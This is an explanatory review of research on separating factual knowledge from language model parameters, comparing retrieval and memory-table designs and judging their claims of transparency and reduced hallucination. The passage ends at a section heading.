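# Separating Factual Knowledge from Language Model Parameters: Judging the Claims about Transparency and Hallucination

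## How language models hold facts, and why people want to move them out

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It calculates these probabilities using numbers called weights or parameters, and even a mid-sized model has billions of them. To set the weights, training software runs the model over books, web pages and encyclopedias, compares its prediction at each position with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely.

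Facts get into a language model's weights during training because they help with prediction, and nobody types them in. In the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769", a grasp of English is enough to make "on" or "in" likely after "Napoleon was born". After "on", some familiarity with biographies is enough to expect a month. But the model can put a high probability on "1769" only if its weights hold something about Napoleon in particular. The training software scores all these predictions by the same formula and adjusts the same weights for each.

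Parametric knowledge means the facts that a model can produce from its trained weights alone. A closed-book test measures this directly, because the model answers without consulting any outside source. In an open-book test, the model can use an external store, which is any collection of facts outside its weights, such as documents or database entries.

In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) explain which facts they would move out of the model with a sentence that gives the date of Napoleon's birth, the town (Ajaccio) and his mother's name (Letizia). They count the fact that Napoleon had a mother, who gave birth to him somewhere on some day, as common knowledge. This is true of everybody, so it helps the model with many other sentences and is worth keeping in the weights. The date, the town and the mother's name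 are specific, and they help with little except sentences about Napoleon. The distinction is not always this clear, since the year 1769 also helps with his age at Waterloo, but it explains why someone would want to separate the two kinds of knowledge.

### Where the facts sit

Facts are hard to separate from the rest of a language model because they don't seem to be stored in one part of the network. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one position in the text to another, and feed-forward layers process each position separately. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes two main hypotheses, one placing facts in the feed-forward layers and the other in the attention layers, along with later work that traces facts through circuits running across both.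 *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) reports an experiment that counts against any simple answer, in which small models without feed-forward layers stored about as many facts as those with them, given enough training.

Earlier researchers had traced single facts to a handful of neurons, the individual units of a feed-forward layer. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search method to grammar. They found one neuron for singular words like "this" and another for plural words like "these", so the method located agreement rules as readily as facts. They doubt that such neurons store knowledge rather than patterns in how words go together.

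Attempts to remove memorized text provide further evidence. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained small models on simple stories, repeating 100 of them 128 times each, and then tried to switch off the neurons that held the repeated stories. Removing these stories made the models worse at predicting other text, whereas removing strings of random tokens memorized the same way did little harm. The experiment tested passages learned by heart and not facts as such, but it shows that knowledge that looks like ordinary language can be held in parts of the model that also process ordinary language.

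Facts and reasoning are not completely mixed together in the weights, though. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) split the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model into components and deleted the ones its average performance was least sensitive to. Closed-book recall of facts got worse, while open-book retrieval of facts and logical reasoning held up. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to move the facts out and keep the reasoning, but arithmetic also got worse.

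Even where a fact has a definite location in a model, a person who looks there sees only numbers. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) examines a one-layer model trained on random facts and finds that the list of numbers representing a subject is a sum of the lists for all its attributes. A small feed-forward network then picks out the attribute needed to answer the question.

### Why obscure facts come out badly

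Language models learn long-tail facts (facts about obscure subjects) badly, mainly because these facts appear so rarely in training text. Allen-Zhu and Li generated biographies of invented people, with details such as birth date and employer, and controlled how often each fact appeared in training. Models stored about twice as much when each fact appeared 1,000 times as when it appeared 100 times. The surrounding text had an even larger effect. When seven out of every eight training tokens were junk, models stored about one-twentieth as much of the useful material at 100 exposures. Putting a marker at the start of each useful passage, much as a web address might identify an encyclopedia article, reduced that loss to a factor of two. Ordinary web text also mixes useful material with junk, and an obscure fact may appear in it far fewer than 100 times.

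Larger models recall more facts, but the gains come slowly. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity, the hardest of which included the research fields of rarely cited computer scientists. Across 93 models with published weights, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added roughly the same number of percentage points to the share of correct answers. Newer models did not do measurably better than older ones of the same size. Li's explanation is that better training methods can fit a reasoning skill into fewer weights, but a model has to store a fact like the founding year of a small museum because it can't be worked out from other facts.

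Li also connects this to hallucination, which is a statement presented as fact that is false or that no source supports. For years Li had asked each new model about Hackergame, a hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o's answer correctly stated that the contest existed but gave invented names for the challenges. By April 2026, several leading models listed real ones. This is an anecdote, but it fits the Napoleon distinction well. The 2024 model had the common knowledge that such contests have named challenges, but lacked the names. Next-token prediction still produces text when a fact is missing, because some continuation always has the highest probability, and that continuation can be a plausible invented name.

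### How much fits

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that language models store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so a fact with *n* equally likely values takes log₂ *n* bits. Their facts are about invented people, which makes the number of bits easy to calculate.

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
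|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 12 months × 28 days × 200 years = 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Field of study | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total per person | | 47.59 |

The working city adds no bits, because it follows from the employer. At two bits per parameter, a birth date takes up the equivalent of eight parameters, and all the facts about one person take up about 24. A model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, enough for the facts about some 294 million such people, not counting their names. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain.

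A mid-sized model could in principle store an encyclopedia, but its training data doesn't repeat the rarer entries often enough for it to learn them. Small models are also limited by capacity. The largest model that Zhao and colleagues trained has 382 million parameters, which can hold about 764 million bits at two bits per parameter. The database they extracted from Wikipedia has 54.6 million entries. That leaves 14 bits per entry, too few to store a birth date, even if none of the capacity is used for grammar.

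The two-bit figure is not settled. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured about 3.6 bits per parameter with random data, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 with a different set-up. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute that there is a fixed rate at all. They searched hard for the best training settings and trained for up to 40,000 passes over the data. The number of facts that a one-layer model could memorize perfectly then grew exponentially with its width, the length of the lists of numbers it works with. They think that earlier studies trained too briefly, including one by Lu and colleagues (2024), which estimated that memorizing the public database Wikidata would take around 1,000 billion parameters.

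The largest dataset in the Purdue study had 49,920 facts, and the headline parameter count excludes a table that stores a separate list of numbers for every entity and grows with the data. The result therefore doesn't show that whole models can store facts with very few parameters. Two bits per parameter is a reasonable rule of thumb for well-trained models on facts that appear often in their training data, but it is too high for rare facts.

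### From knowledge bases to external stores

In 2019 Petroni and colleagues asked whether language models could serve as knowledge bases, and showed that trained models could supply many facts without consulting an external source. In 2020 Guu and colleagues built retrieval into pre-training, the long first stage of training on general text. The same year, Lewis and colleagues introduced retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches passages related to a prompt and places them in the model's input before it answers. In 2022 Borgeaud and colleagues scaled the external store up to trillions of tokens. A model in any of these systems could still learn the same facts in its weights. In 2025 Zhao and colleagues tried to prevent this with externalization, which trains a model so that chosen facts come from an external store and its weights are never trained to produce them. They called the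 result a large memory language model and later, more aptly, a limited memory language model.

### What the designers claim

People want to keep facts outside the weights partly because a database entry is easy to correct or delete, and because a model that does not have to memorize facts can be smaller. The two claims that matter most for trust are that such models fabricate less and are more transparent.

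The first claim rests on two mechanisms. A model that fetches a date does not have to guess it, and when the store has no answer, the failed lookup (one query to the store and what it returns) can be detected. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) write in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* that requests for knowledge outside the database "trigger detectable lookup failures", whereas ordinary models with RAG typically fall back on what is in their weights. They do not promise perfect accuracy, since the database can contain errors and a loosely matched query can return the wrong entry. More correct answers also don't prove that a model invents fewer, because it can answer more questions correctly and still be just as likely to guess at the rest.

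"Transparency" covers three different things, and a system can have some of them without the others:

1. A person can read the stored facts.
2. A person can trace an answer to a source.
3. A person can understand the computation that produced the answer.

The word's appeal comes mostly from the third, though most of the evidence concerns the first two. A recent system shows how much they can differ. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose store consists of short passages copied word for word from its training documents, each linked to its source. When a fact should come next, the model produces a special marker. The software then takes the list of numbers inside the network at that moment, finds the stored entry with the most similar list, and pastes that entry's text into the answer.

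Suppose someone asks this model for Napoleon's date of birth and gets April 20, 1808. Anyone can read the entry and follow its link to a genuine article, which turns out to be about his nephew, Napoleon III. But the query was a list of numbers, so a reader can't tell whether the query was for the wrong man or the right query was matched to the wrong entry. This kind of error is common. On a test about obscure subjects, Feldman and colleagues traced most of the mistakes of one of their models to incorrect retrievals. In the earlier design of Zhao and colleagues, the model writes its query in words, "Napoleon" and "Birth Date", so a reader could see a wrong name, though not how the network's weights produced those words.

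## Choosing where the facts are kept

Most designs add an external store without stopping the network from memorizing the same facts. The store can contain passages of text, single words or rows of numbers, and designs also differ in how this content affects the prediction. These choices largely determine what a person can check afterwards.

### Passages in the prompt

RAG is the easiest design to inspect, because its store is ordinary text. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, built the original system on a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018. It works in five steps:

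1. Split the documents. Software cuts every article into passages of 100 words, which makes 21 million passages.
2. Embed the passages. A small network, the encoder, converts each passage into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Earlier training has adjusted the encoder so that a question and a passage that answers it get similar lists.
3. Search. Another encoder converts the user's question into a list of the same length. Software multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and picks the passages with the highest totals (five or ten of them during training).
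4. Insert the passages. Software places the retrieved text next to the question in the model's input.
5. Generate. The language model writes the answer.

The 2020 system processes each passage separately and then averages the results, giving more weight to passages that match the question better. Suppose the search gives one passage about Napoleon a weight of 0.7 and a second passage 0.3, and the model gives "1769" a probability of 0.9 with the first passage in its input and 0.2 with the second. The overall probability of "1769" is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Current systems usually put all the passages into one prompt, which makes the averaging unnecessary.

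Because the passages stay outside the network, an operator can replace them without retraining. Lewis and colleagues tested this with 82 political offices, such as President of Peru, whose holders changed between December 2016 and December 2018. The model correctly named 70% of the 2016 office-holders when its store was the 2016 Wikipedia, and 68% of the 2018 office-holders when its store was the 2018 version. Accuracy fell to 12% or less when the store and the question came from different years, so for facts like these, the answers depended on which version was in the store.

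The network had still memorized a good deal. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer to a question from a set asked by Google users, the model answered correctly 11.8% of the time. Some of those passages may have held hints, but an example about Ernest Hemingway is more direct evidence of memorization. When the model wrote a quiz clue about him, the passage that mentions *The Sun Also Rises* strongly influenced the word "Sun" but had much less influence on the rest of the title. The same kind of language model, given no passages, could also complete "The Sun" to the full title. The passage had steered the model towards a title already in its weights. A reader who saw the passage next to the clue would reasonably assume that the whole title came from it.

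### Mixing two predictions

A store can also vote directly on the next word. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, ran a trained model over a collection of Wikipedia articles and saved one entry for each of its 103 million tokens. The entry pairs the token with the list of 1,024 numbers that the network had computed from the text before it. To predict a new word, software finds the 1,024 saved lists closest to the current one. Each of them votes for the token that followed it, and a closer match gets a much larger vote. The nearest-neighbour language model then mixes the result with the network's own prediction:

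p(y | x) = λ · p_store(y | x) + (1 − λ) · p_network(y | x)

Here *x* is the text so far, *y* is a possible next token, and λ is the weight given to the store, between 0 and 1. A value of 0.25 worked best on this collection.

One of the test sentences describes a singer's first operatic performance, in 1909, "as Micaela in Bizet's", and the next word is "Carmen". The network alone gave "Carmen" a probability of 0.167. The closest match in the store was a sentence about Mahler bringing new operas to a theatre, "including Bizet's", which also continued with "Carmen". This and the other matches gave "Carmen" a probability of 0.624. Combining the two, with a weight of 0.25 on the store and 0.75 on the network, raised the probability of the correct word to 0.25 × 0.624 + 0.75 × 0.167 = 0.28.

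The formula also shows how a memorized error can persist despite a correct lookup. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to a wrong word and 0.1 to the right word, while the store puts all its weight on the right word. With λ at 0.25, the right word ends up with 0.25 + 0.075 = 0.325 and the wrong one with 0.675. At this λ, even a store that puts all its weight on the right word can correct the error only if the network's probabilities for the two words differ by less than one-third. Raising λ above one-half removes that limit, but the model then also relies more on the store when a match is misleading. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a λ of 0.65 worked best when they attached a store of novels to a model trained on Wikipedia.

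Looking up similar sentences in the store improved predictions even though the network had already trained on the same text. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better), fell from 18.65 to 16.12. The store typically helped most with rare patterns, such as names and facts. Khandelwal and colleagues also trained a network until it had memorized the whole collection and used that network in place of the store. This lowered perplexity by only 0.1, while the store lowered it by 1.9 on the same test.

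A person can trace a vote back to the sentence it came from, but that sentence only shows that a word once followed similar text. The Mahler sentence is decent evidence that Bizet wrote *Carmen*, but it has no bearing on what the singer performed in 1909.

### Retrieved text inside the network

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) describes RETRO (short for Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer), which feeds retrieved text into the middle layers of the network instead of the prompt. RETRO divides the text it is processing into chunks of 64 tokens. For each chunk, software searches the store for similar chunks and fetches each match together with the 64 tokens that followed it in the original document. If a chunk is about Napoleon's birth in Ajaccio, the text after a match may well give the date.

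An encoder turns the retrieved text into a list of numbers for each token. The main network reads these lists through cross-attention, which draws on the retrieved text rather than on other positions in the same text, as ordinary attention does. The software scores how well each retrieved token matches the current position, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted mix to the numbers at that position. RETRO does this in every third layer, starting with the sixth. The matches for one chunk affect only its last token and the chunk after it, because otherwise the search would give the model information about words it has not yet predicted.

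RETRO's store held 600 billion tokens during training and 1.75 trillion during testing. On the same kind of Google questions, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 30.4% closed-book, and a 7.5-billion-parameter RETRO model scored 45.5% with Wikipedia passages. Some competing systems did better. Borgeaud and colleagues suggest that RETRO made too little use of the retrieved text, and they wanted ways of "forcing" it to rely on that text more.

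A person can inspect or change the retrieved chunks, or remove offensive ones from the store. But the model was trained on the same collection that supplied the store, so deleting a passage doesn't remove anything the network learned from it. Borgeaud and colleagues propose deleting private text from the store, but they acknowledge that guaranteeing none of it remains in the weights would require a special training method.

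They also added retrieval to existing models by freezing the original weights and training only the new parts, which made up less than 10% of the weights in the 7-billion-parameter model. With retrieval switched off, such a model performs exactly as it did before, so every fact it had memorized is still in its weights, although the model now also has a store that anyone can read.

### Tables that training fills in

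All the stores so far consist of text that somebody wrote, even where the search relies on lists of numbers. Engram, developed at Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek, has a table of numbers that training fills in. Cheng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe it as memory that sits beside the network. (Cheng and colleagues renamed it Deep Sparse Embedding for the version they published at a conference in July 2026, but most later work says Engram.)

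At each position, the software takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, treating variants such as "Apple" and "apple" as the same. It turns each sequence into a row number using a hash function, which is a fixed calculation. There are far more word sequences than rows, so unrelated sequences often share a row. Engram therefore uses eight hash functions for each sequence length and joins the sixteen resulting rows, so two sequences are unlikely to share all their rows.

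The same words always lead to the same rows, whatever the rest of the sentence is about. A gate adjusts for this by controlling how much of the fetched content enters the network:

α = σ(h · k / √d)

In this formula, *h* is the list of numbers the network has computed for the current position, *k* is a list computed from the fetched rows, and *d* is the length of each list. The function σ maps any number into the range 0 to 1. If the expression in brackets is 2, the gate is 0.88 and most of the content goes through; if it is −2, the gate is 0.12. Cheng and colleagues found high gate values at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way", but also at the end of "By the way". The table apparently stores whatever helps after a familiar phrase, and only some of that is factual.

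To find out what the table adds, they trained two models of 26.7 billion parameters on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which the feed-forward layers consist of many smaller networks ("experts") and only a few of these run for each token. One model has 72 such experts per layer. The other has 55, and the parameters saved go into a 5.7-billion-parameter table. A third, larger model has a bigger table on the same network. The scores are percentages:

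| Test | No table | Table of 5.7 billion | Table of 18.5 billion (39.5 billion parameters in all) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (obscure subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |

At equal size, the table added 0.2 points on questions about obscure subjects and 5.0 points on reasoning, which is odd for a store of facts. Cheng and colleagues suggest that an ordinary model needs about six layers to combine the words "Diana, Princess of Wales" into a representation of one person, while a table can supply something like that representation early on, leaving more layers for other work. Consistent with this, layer 5 of the model with the table most resembled roughly layer 12 of the model without it.

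Cheng and colleagues then switched the table off in the finished model. The model kept only 29 to 44% of its score on tests of factual knowledge, with TriviaQA the lowest, but 81 to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the supplied text. They conclude that the table is "the primary repository for parametric knowledge".

The two experiments measure different things, which is why their results seem to conflict. With its table switched off, the model keeps 29% of its TriviaQA score of 50.7, or about 15, while the model that never had a table scored 48.8. So a network of the same size learns most of the lost facts without a table. Switching the table off shows how much this network came to depend on it during training, not how much the table added. Cheng and colleagues also warn that some of the drop may occur because the network had never run without its table before.

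An image-generation experiment shows how large that effect can be. *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation? (2026)* describes an image generator with an Engram table, scored by how far its images are from real ones (lower is better). Shutting the gate in the trained generator raised the score to about 115. But a generator trained from scratch with a table of random noise scored 2.53, close to the 2.43 reached with a learned table. The generator therefore depended heavily on the pathway but hardly at all on the table's contents. Text may well be different, since names and facts give a table more to store, but a collapse in performance after switching off a component is clearly weak evidence about what that component stores.

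The largest test so far suggests that tables in language models hold real knowledge. DeepSeek built such tables into DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, where they take up 203 gigabytes, 40% of the model's files. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, set every table entry to zero, and the model's PopQA score dropped from 52.4 to about 15.6. The answers were still well formed, but the facts in them were wrong.

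Chen and colleagues also compressed the tables to about one bit per number, which damages their contents without removing them. Scores fell by 6.2 points on the least popular quarter of subjects and 1.5 on the most popular quarter. Asked who wrote *The Pianoplayers*, the original model correctly answered Anthony Burgess. The gate was nearly shut at the word "The" (0.035) and most open across the three tokens of "Pianoplayers" (0.20 to 0.26), so the table contributed most at the obscure name. With the compressed table, the model answered Ellen Gilchrist. Because a hash function always returns some row, a lookup never fails, and a user has no sign that the stored information was damaged.

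Adding a table does not guarantee that the model will use it, either. *Think Twice (2026)*, the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes two models whose gates were almost completely closed after training, with an average value of at most 0.014. Removing the memory made almost no difference. *Think Twice* suggests that the early layers were already combining neighbouring words by themselves, and that too many word sequences shared the same rows.

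### Editing a row

Correcting a fact in a RAG store means changing a sentence. The rows of a learned table correspond to word sequences, so a fact has no single row to correct. "The employer of Alex" and "Where does Alex work?" lead to different rows, so correcting the rows for one can leave the other with the old answer. "Of Alex" also occurs in "the sister of Alex", so changing its row can disturb an unrelated fact.

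*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by having the model rephrase each fact in several ways, calculating what the table would have to supply for the model to give the new answer, and then solving for changes to all the affected rows at once. Rows for short or common phrases get smaller changes. After 2,000 edits, the model gave the new answer 99.5% of the time with the original wording and 97.0% of the time with new wordings. Retraining the rows for the original wording achieved 99.0% on that wording but only 59.1% on new ones. Accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 86.8% to 85.2%.

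This result is good for anyone who needs to update such a model, although Cai and colleagues ran their test on LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has a similar table but no gate like Engram's. The method doesn't make the table more readable. The editor never learns what a row meant before the change, and has to question the model afterwards to see whether the change worked. *TF-Engram (2026)*, which proposes building such tables without training, points out that a learned table is "not simply a static external database", because its contents develop together with one particular model.

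### A second network as the store

Memory Decoder replaces the store in the nearest-neighbour design with another network. In *Memory Decoder at Scale*, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026) first built a store from 207 billion tokens of text and recorded the predictions its entries gave at each position. They then trained a memory network to reproduce those predictions and to predict the text itself. The system no longer needs the store when it answers. The main network and the memory network process the same text in parallel, and a weight α mixes their predictions, as λ does in Khandelwal and colleagues' system.

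Adding a memory of 6.9 billion parameters to Pythia-410M, a small open model, raised its average over 17 tests from 29.86 to 37.34. The combined model scores slightly higher than Pythia-12B, which averages 37.24, and has 39% fewer parameters in total. Wei and colleagues present this as evidence that memory and reasoning don't have to share one set of weights. But their memory network began as a copy of Pythia-6.9B, a complete language model that scores 36.30 on its own. Much of the improvement could come from attaching a small model to a large one, and the large one still stores facts and grammar in the same weights.

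Wei and colleagues also report that a memory network trained on biology texts repeats them more faithfully than an ordinary model. Given the start of a training example, it reproduced the next 16 tokens exactly in 49.7% of cases, compared with 42.4% for a model with the same data and training budget. They describe this as "stronger traceability to its training data", which is generous, because reciting a passage doesn't identify its source. A person could recognize the passage only by having the training text at hand.

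Some of the same researchers have since added a store of facts that people can read. Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Mixture-of-Memories* that compressing knowledge into parameters "gives up direct writability", since any correction requires retraining or rebuilding the memory. Their system keeps two memory networks for general prediction and puts new facts in a separate list of question-and-answer pairs, each with a record of its source. If a gate classifies a stored entry as fitting the user's question, the system copies out the answer.

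### Separate and readable

*ExplicitLM* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes another design, which falls between text and numbers. The network has a bank of one million entries, each a sequence of up to 16 tokens that software can turn back into words. Only 20% of the entries are fixed facts from Wikipedia. Training fills the other 80% with whatever patterns help prediction, so the words in those entries may not form a statement.

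The table below compares all these designs and the two that use externalization, which are the limited memory models of Zhao and colleagues and of Feldman and colleagues.

| Design | Can a person read an entry? | Does it come with a source? | Can a person edit it alone? | Does the network still memorize? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG (Lewis and colleagues) | Yes, a passage | Yes, the article | Yes | Yes |
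| Nearest-neighbour model (Khandelwal and colleagues) | Partly: a word with a list of numbers | Yes, if the software saves its position in the text | Yes, but one fact can have many entries | Yes |
| RETRO (Borgeaud and colleagues) | Yes, a chunk and its continuation | Yes, the document | Yes | Yes |
| ExplicitLM (Yu and colleagues) | Yes, though most are learned patterns | Yes, for the fixed facts | Yes, for the fixed facts | Yes |
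| Engram (Cheng and colleagues) | No | No | No, a fact involves several shared rows | Yes, in the table and the rest of the network |
| Memory Decoder (Wei and colleagues) | No, it has no entries | No | No | Yes, in both networks |
| Mixture-of-Memories, list of facts (Lu and colleagues) | Yes, a question and answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limited memory model (Zhao and colleagues) | Yes, a database entry | Only in general: Wikipedia | Yes | Training discourages it for the chosen facts |
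| Co-LMLM (Feldman and colleagues) | Yes, a short passage, though the query is numbers | Yes, a link | Yes | Training discourages it for the chosen facts |

Engram's memory is about as separate from the rest of the model as a memory can be. Cheng and colleagues moved a table of 100 billion parameters from the graphics processors into the computer's ordinary memory, and the model ran less than 3% slower. An engineer can locate the table in the hardware, measure it and switch it off, but nobody can read it to find out what it stores about Napoleon. Memory Decoder is as easy to detach, and its contents are also unreadable. The developers of such systems may be right that the architecture separates knowledge from reasoning, but this separation does not make the facts open to inspection.

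The opposite case is at least as common. RAG and RETRO pair a store that anybody can read with a network that holds many of the same facts in its weights. Someone who checks every passage in the store has therefore checked only one possible source of an answer. A company could correct a wrong date in its documents and still get the old one from the model.

Externalization is the only approach in the table that is meant to provide both a store that people can read and a network that doesn't keep its own copy of the same facts. Opening the database shows whether the store is readable, but whether the network keeps its own copy depends entirely on how it is trained.

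## Training a model to look facts up instead of memorizing them

Externalization keeps most of the ordinary training procedure, but it marks the facts in the text, inserts a lookup before each one, and stops scoring the model on whatever the store will supply. The details differ considerably between systems, and this section uses Napoleon's date of birth as an example to compare them.

### A lookup in the middle of a sentence

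The limited memory language model, or LMLM, comes from Cornell University. It stores each fact as a triple made up of an entity (Napoleon), a relation (Birth Date) and a value (August 15, 1769). Before training starts, a separate model called the annotator inserts a lookup into the sentence just before the date. The training text then consists of these pieces, in order:

| Piece of text | Scored in training? | What supplies it when the model answers? |
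|---|---|---|
| "Napoleon was born on" | Yes | The model |
| A marker that opens the lookup | Yes | The model |
| The query: "Napoleon", a separator, "Birth Date" | Yes | The model |
| A marker that requests the value | Yes | The model |
| The returned value: "August 15, 1769" | No | The database |
| A marker that closes the lookup | No | The software |
| The rest of the sentence: "August 15, 1769." | Yes | The model |

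The score is called the loss, and training software adjusts the weights to lower it. Zhao and colleagues use the usual formula with one extra factor, *m*:

L = −Σ m_t · log p(x_t | x_1 … x_(t−1))

Here *x_t* is the token at position *t*, and *p* is the probability the model assigned to it given all the preceding tokens. The mask, *m_t*, is 0 for the returned value and the closing marker, and 1 for every other token. In ordinary training it is always 1. With natural logarithms, an unmasked token with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.7. A masked token adds nothing at any probability, so training never adjusts the weights to make "1769" more likely at that position.

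The second copy of the date does count toward the loss, but the date is already in the model's input, a few tokens back, and copying works equally well for every fact. Suppose the model copies "1769" with a probability of 0.99. The loss on that token is 0.01, so memorizing Napoleon's birth year could reduce the loss by at most 0.01, compared with 4.6 for a model that has no lookup and starts from a probability of 0.01. The model still has to learn when to open a lookup and how to word the query, but that is mostly common knowledge. For example, "was born on" calls for a birth date, whoever the person is.

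Three models prepared the text. GPT-4o first annotated a small set of passages. It could read each passage in full, so some of its queries relied on details from later in the passage, which a model writing from left to right would not have. Zhao and colleagues therefore deliberately undertrained a second model on these annotations and removed the 10% of lookups it predicted least well. They then trained a third model on the cleaned set and used it to annotate about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The facts it marked became the database, which has 9.5 million entities and 8.5 million differently worded relations.

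They also tested how many of these facts to move out. They ranked the facts by how much a lookup helped the model predict them, then trained models with only the top quarter, half, three-quarters or 90% moved out. Predictions and factual precision kept improving as the share rose, and scores on general language tests held steady. Moving out all the facts that fit into a triple worked best.

When the finished model writes a query, the software converts it into an embedding and looks for the most similar entry. This approximate matching lets "Napoleon, Birthday" find the entry for "Napoleon, Birth Date". If the best similarity is below 0.6, the software returns the word "unknown" and the model continues from there, although it had no training on such cases. (On a fill-in-the-blank test, the software instead let the model continue as if it had made no lookup.)

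Zhao and colleagues print a sample biography of the Japanese footballer Ko Itakura in which a lookup goes wrong. The model queried the database for "Joined Club Year", and the database returned "Kawasaki Frontale", a club. The model then wrote that he had joined in 2013. The year was not in the returned value, so it came from the network. A stricter method allows only queries that exist in the database, but it lowered the factual precision of the larger model's biographies from 31.9% to 23.5%, perhaps because the database was too small for this restriction.

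### What the mask leaves open

The mask removes a reason for the model to memorize a fact, but the weights can still store that fact because the model can learn the same information in other ways.

Most obviously, the annotator can miss a mention of a fact, and the model then trains on it like any other text. In a check of Co-LMLM, the later Cornell system, the annotators missed 19 of 723 facts, or 2.6%. If such misses are random, a fact that appears 1,000 times in the training text will be left unmasked about 26 times, while a fact that appears once will probably be masked. Famous facts are therefore the most likely to stay in the weights.

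Other sentences can also reveal a fact. For example, an unmarked passage giving Napoleon's age as 45 at the Battle of Waterloo in June 1815 implies that he was born in 1769 or 1770.

The queries are a third route for facts to enter the weights, since the model trains on their wording. Itakura's biography began from a prompt that gave only his name, yet the model's first query was for his "Position". Unless that was a lucky guess, the weights contained the information that he was a footballer, even though his actual position came from the database.

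Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights. To test the mask, they trained models on facts about invented authors and tracked the loss on the returned values. The loss dropped quickly with ordinary training but stayed high with the mask. This is good evidence that masking prevents a model from learning facts directly from the returned values. But the invented authors appear nowhere else in the training text, so the experiment couldn't show much about whether a model still learns facts indirectly from other text.

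### A query that nobody writes

Triples work better for birth dates than for facts like a writer's nine months with a school basketball team. Co-LMLM, which appeared in July 2026, stores short spans of text instead. Its query is the network's hidden state, the list of numbers that the last layer outputs at that point in the text.

In the Napoleon sentence, the annotators mark "August 15, 1769" as a fact and write a question that it answers, such as "When was Napoleon born?" Training then minimizes two losses together:

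L = L_next-token + 0.25 · L_contrastive

The next-token loss uses the same kind of mask as LMLM's. The model is trained to produce the marker that opens a lookup, but not the fact or the closing marker.

The contrastive loss teaches the network to search. Let *f* be the hidden state at the opening marker in the document, and *q* the hidden state that the same network computes at the end of the question. The software scales both lists to length 1 and compares them as in a RAG search, which gives a similarity between −1 and 1. It then compares each fact with all the questions in the current batch of training text:

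share_i = exp(f_i · q_i / τ) / Σ_k exp(f_i · q_k / τ)

The top of the fraction measures how well fact *i* matches its own question, and the bottom adds up its matches with every question in the batch. The constant τ is 0.07, which magnifies small differences in similarity. Suppose the Napoleon position has a similarity of 0.8 with its own question and 0.6 with the only other question in the batch, "When was Napoleon III born?" The fraction is then 0.95. The loss is the negative logarithm of the fraction, here 0.06, and it would be 0.69 if the two similarities were equal. Feldman and colleagues average this loss over all the facts, then average the result with the loss calculated in the other direction, from each question to its fact.

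To build the store, software runs the trained model over the annotated documents once more and saves the hidden state at every opening marker, together with the words of the fact that follows. It doesn't save the questions, which are needed only during training. "Napoleon was born on" and "Bonaparte came into the world on" share few words, but both lead to much the same question, so training makes their hidden states more similar.

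Once the model has written "Napoleon was born on" and the opening marker, the software inserts the text of the most similar entry and adds the closing marker. The model then restates the fact and continues. If the best similarity is below 0.7, the software inserts nothing and the model generates text as usual, so it can answer from its weights. Someone who sees only the finished sentence can't tell whether the software inserted an entry.

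The method depends on the model producing the lookup marker at the right moment. When asked who wrote the screenplay of the silent film *Mary's Ankle*, Co-LMLM looked up the year, the genre and the director, but never the screenwriter. When Feldman and colleagues forced a lookup before the answer, it retrieved the right name. Across 1,399 questions about obscure subjects, forced lookups corrected 101 wrong answers but made 63 right ones wrong. LMLM also needed help producing markers, so Zhao and colleagues artificially raised their probability when it generated biographies.

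### Deciding what counts as a fact

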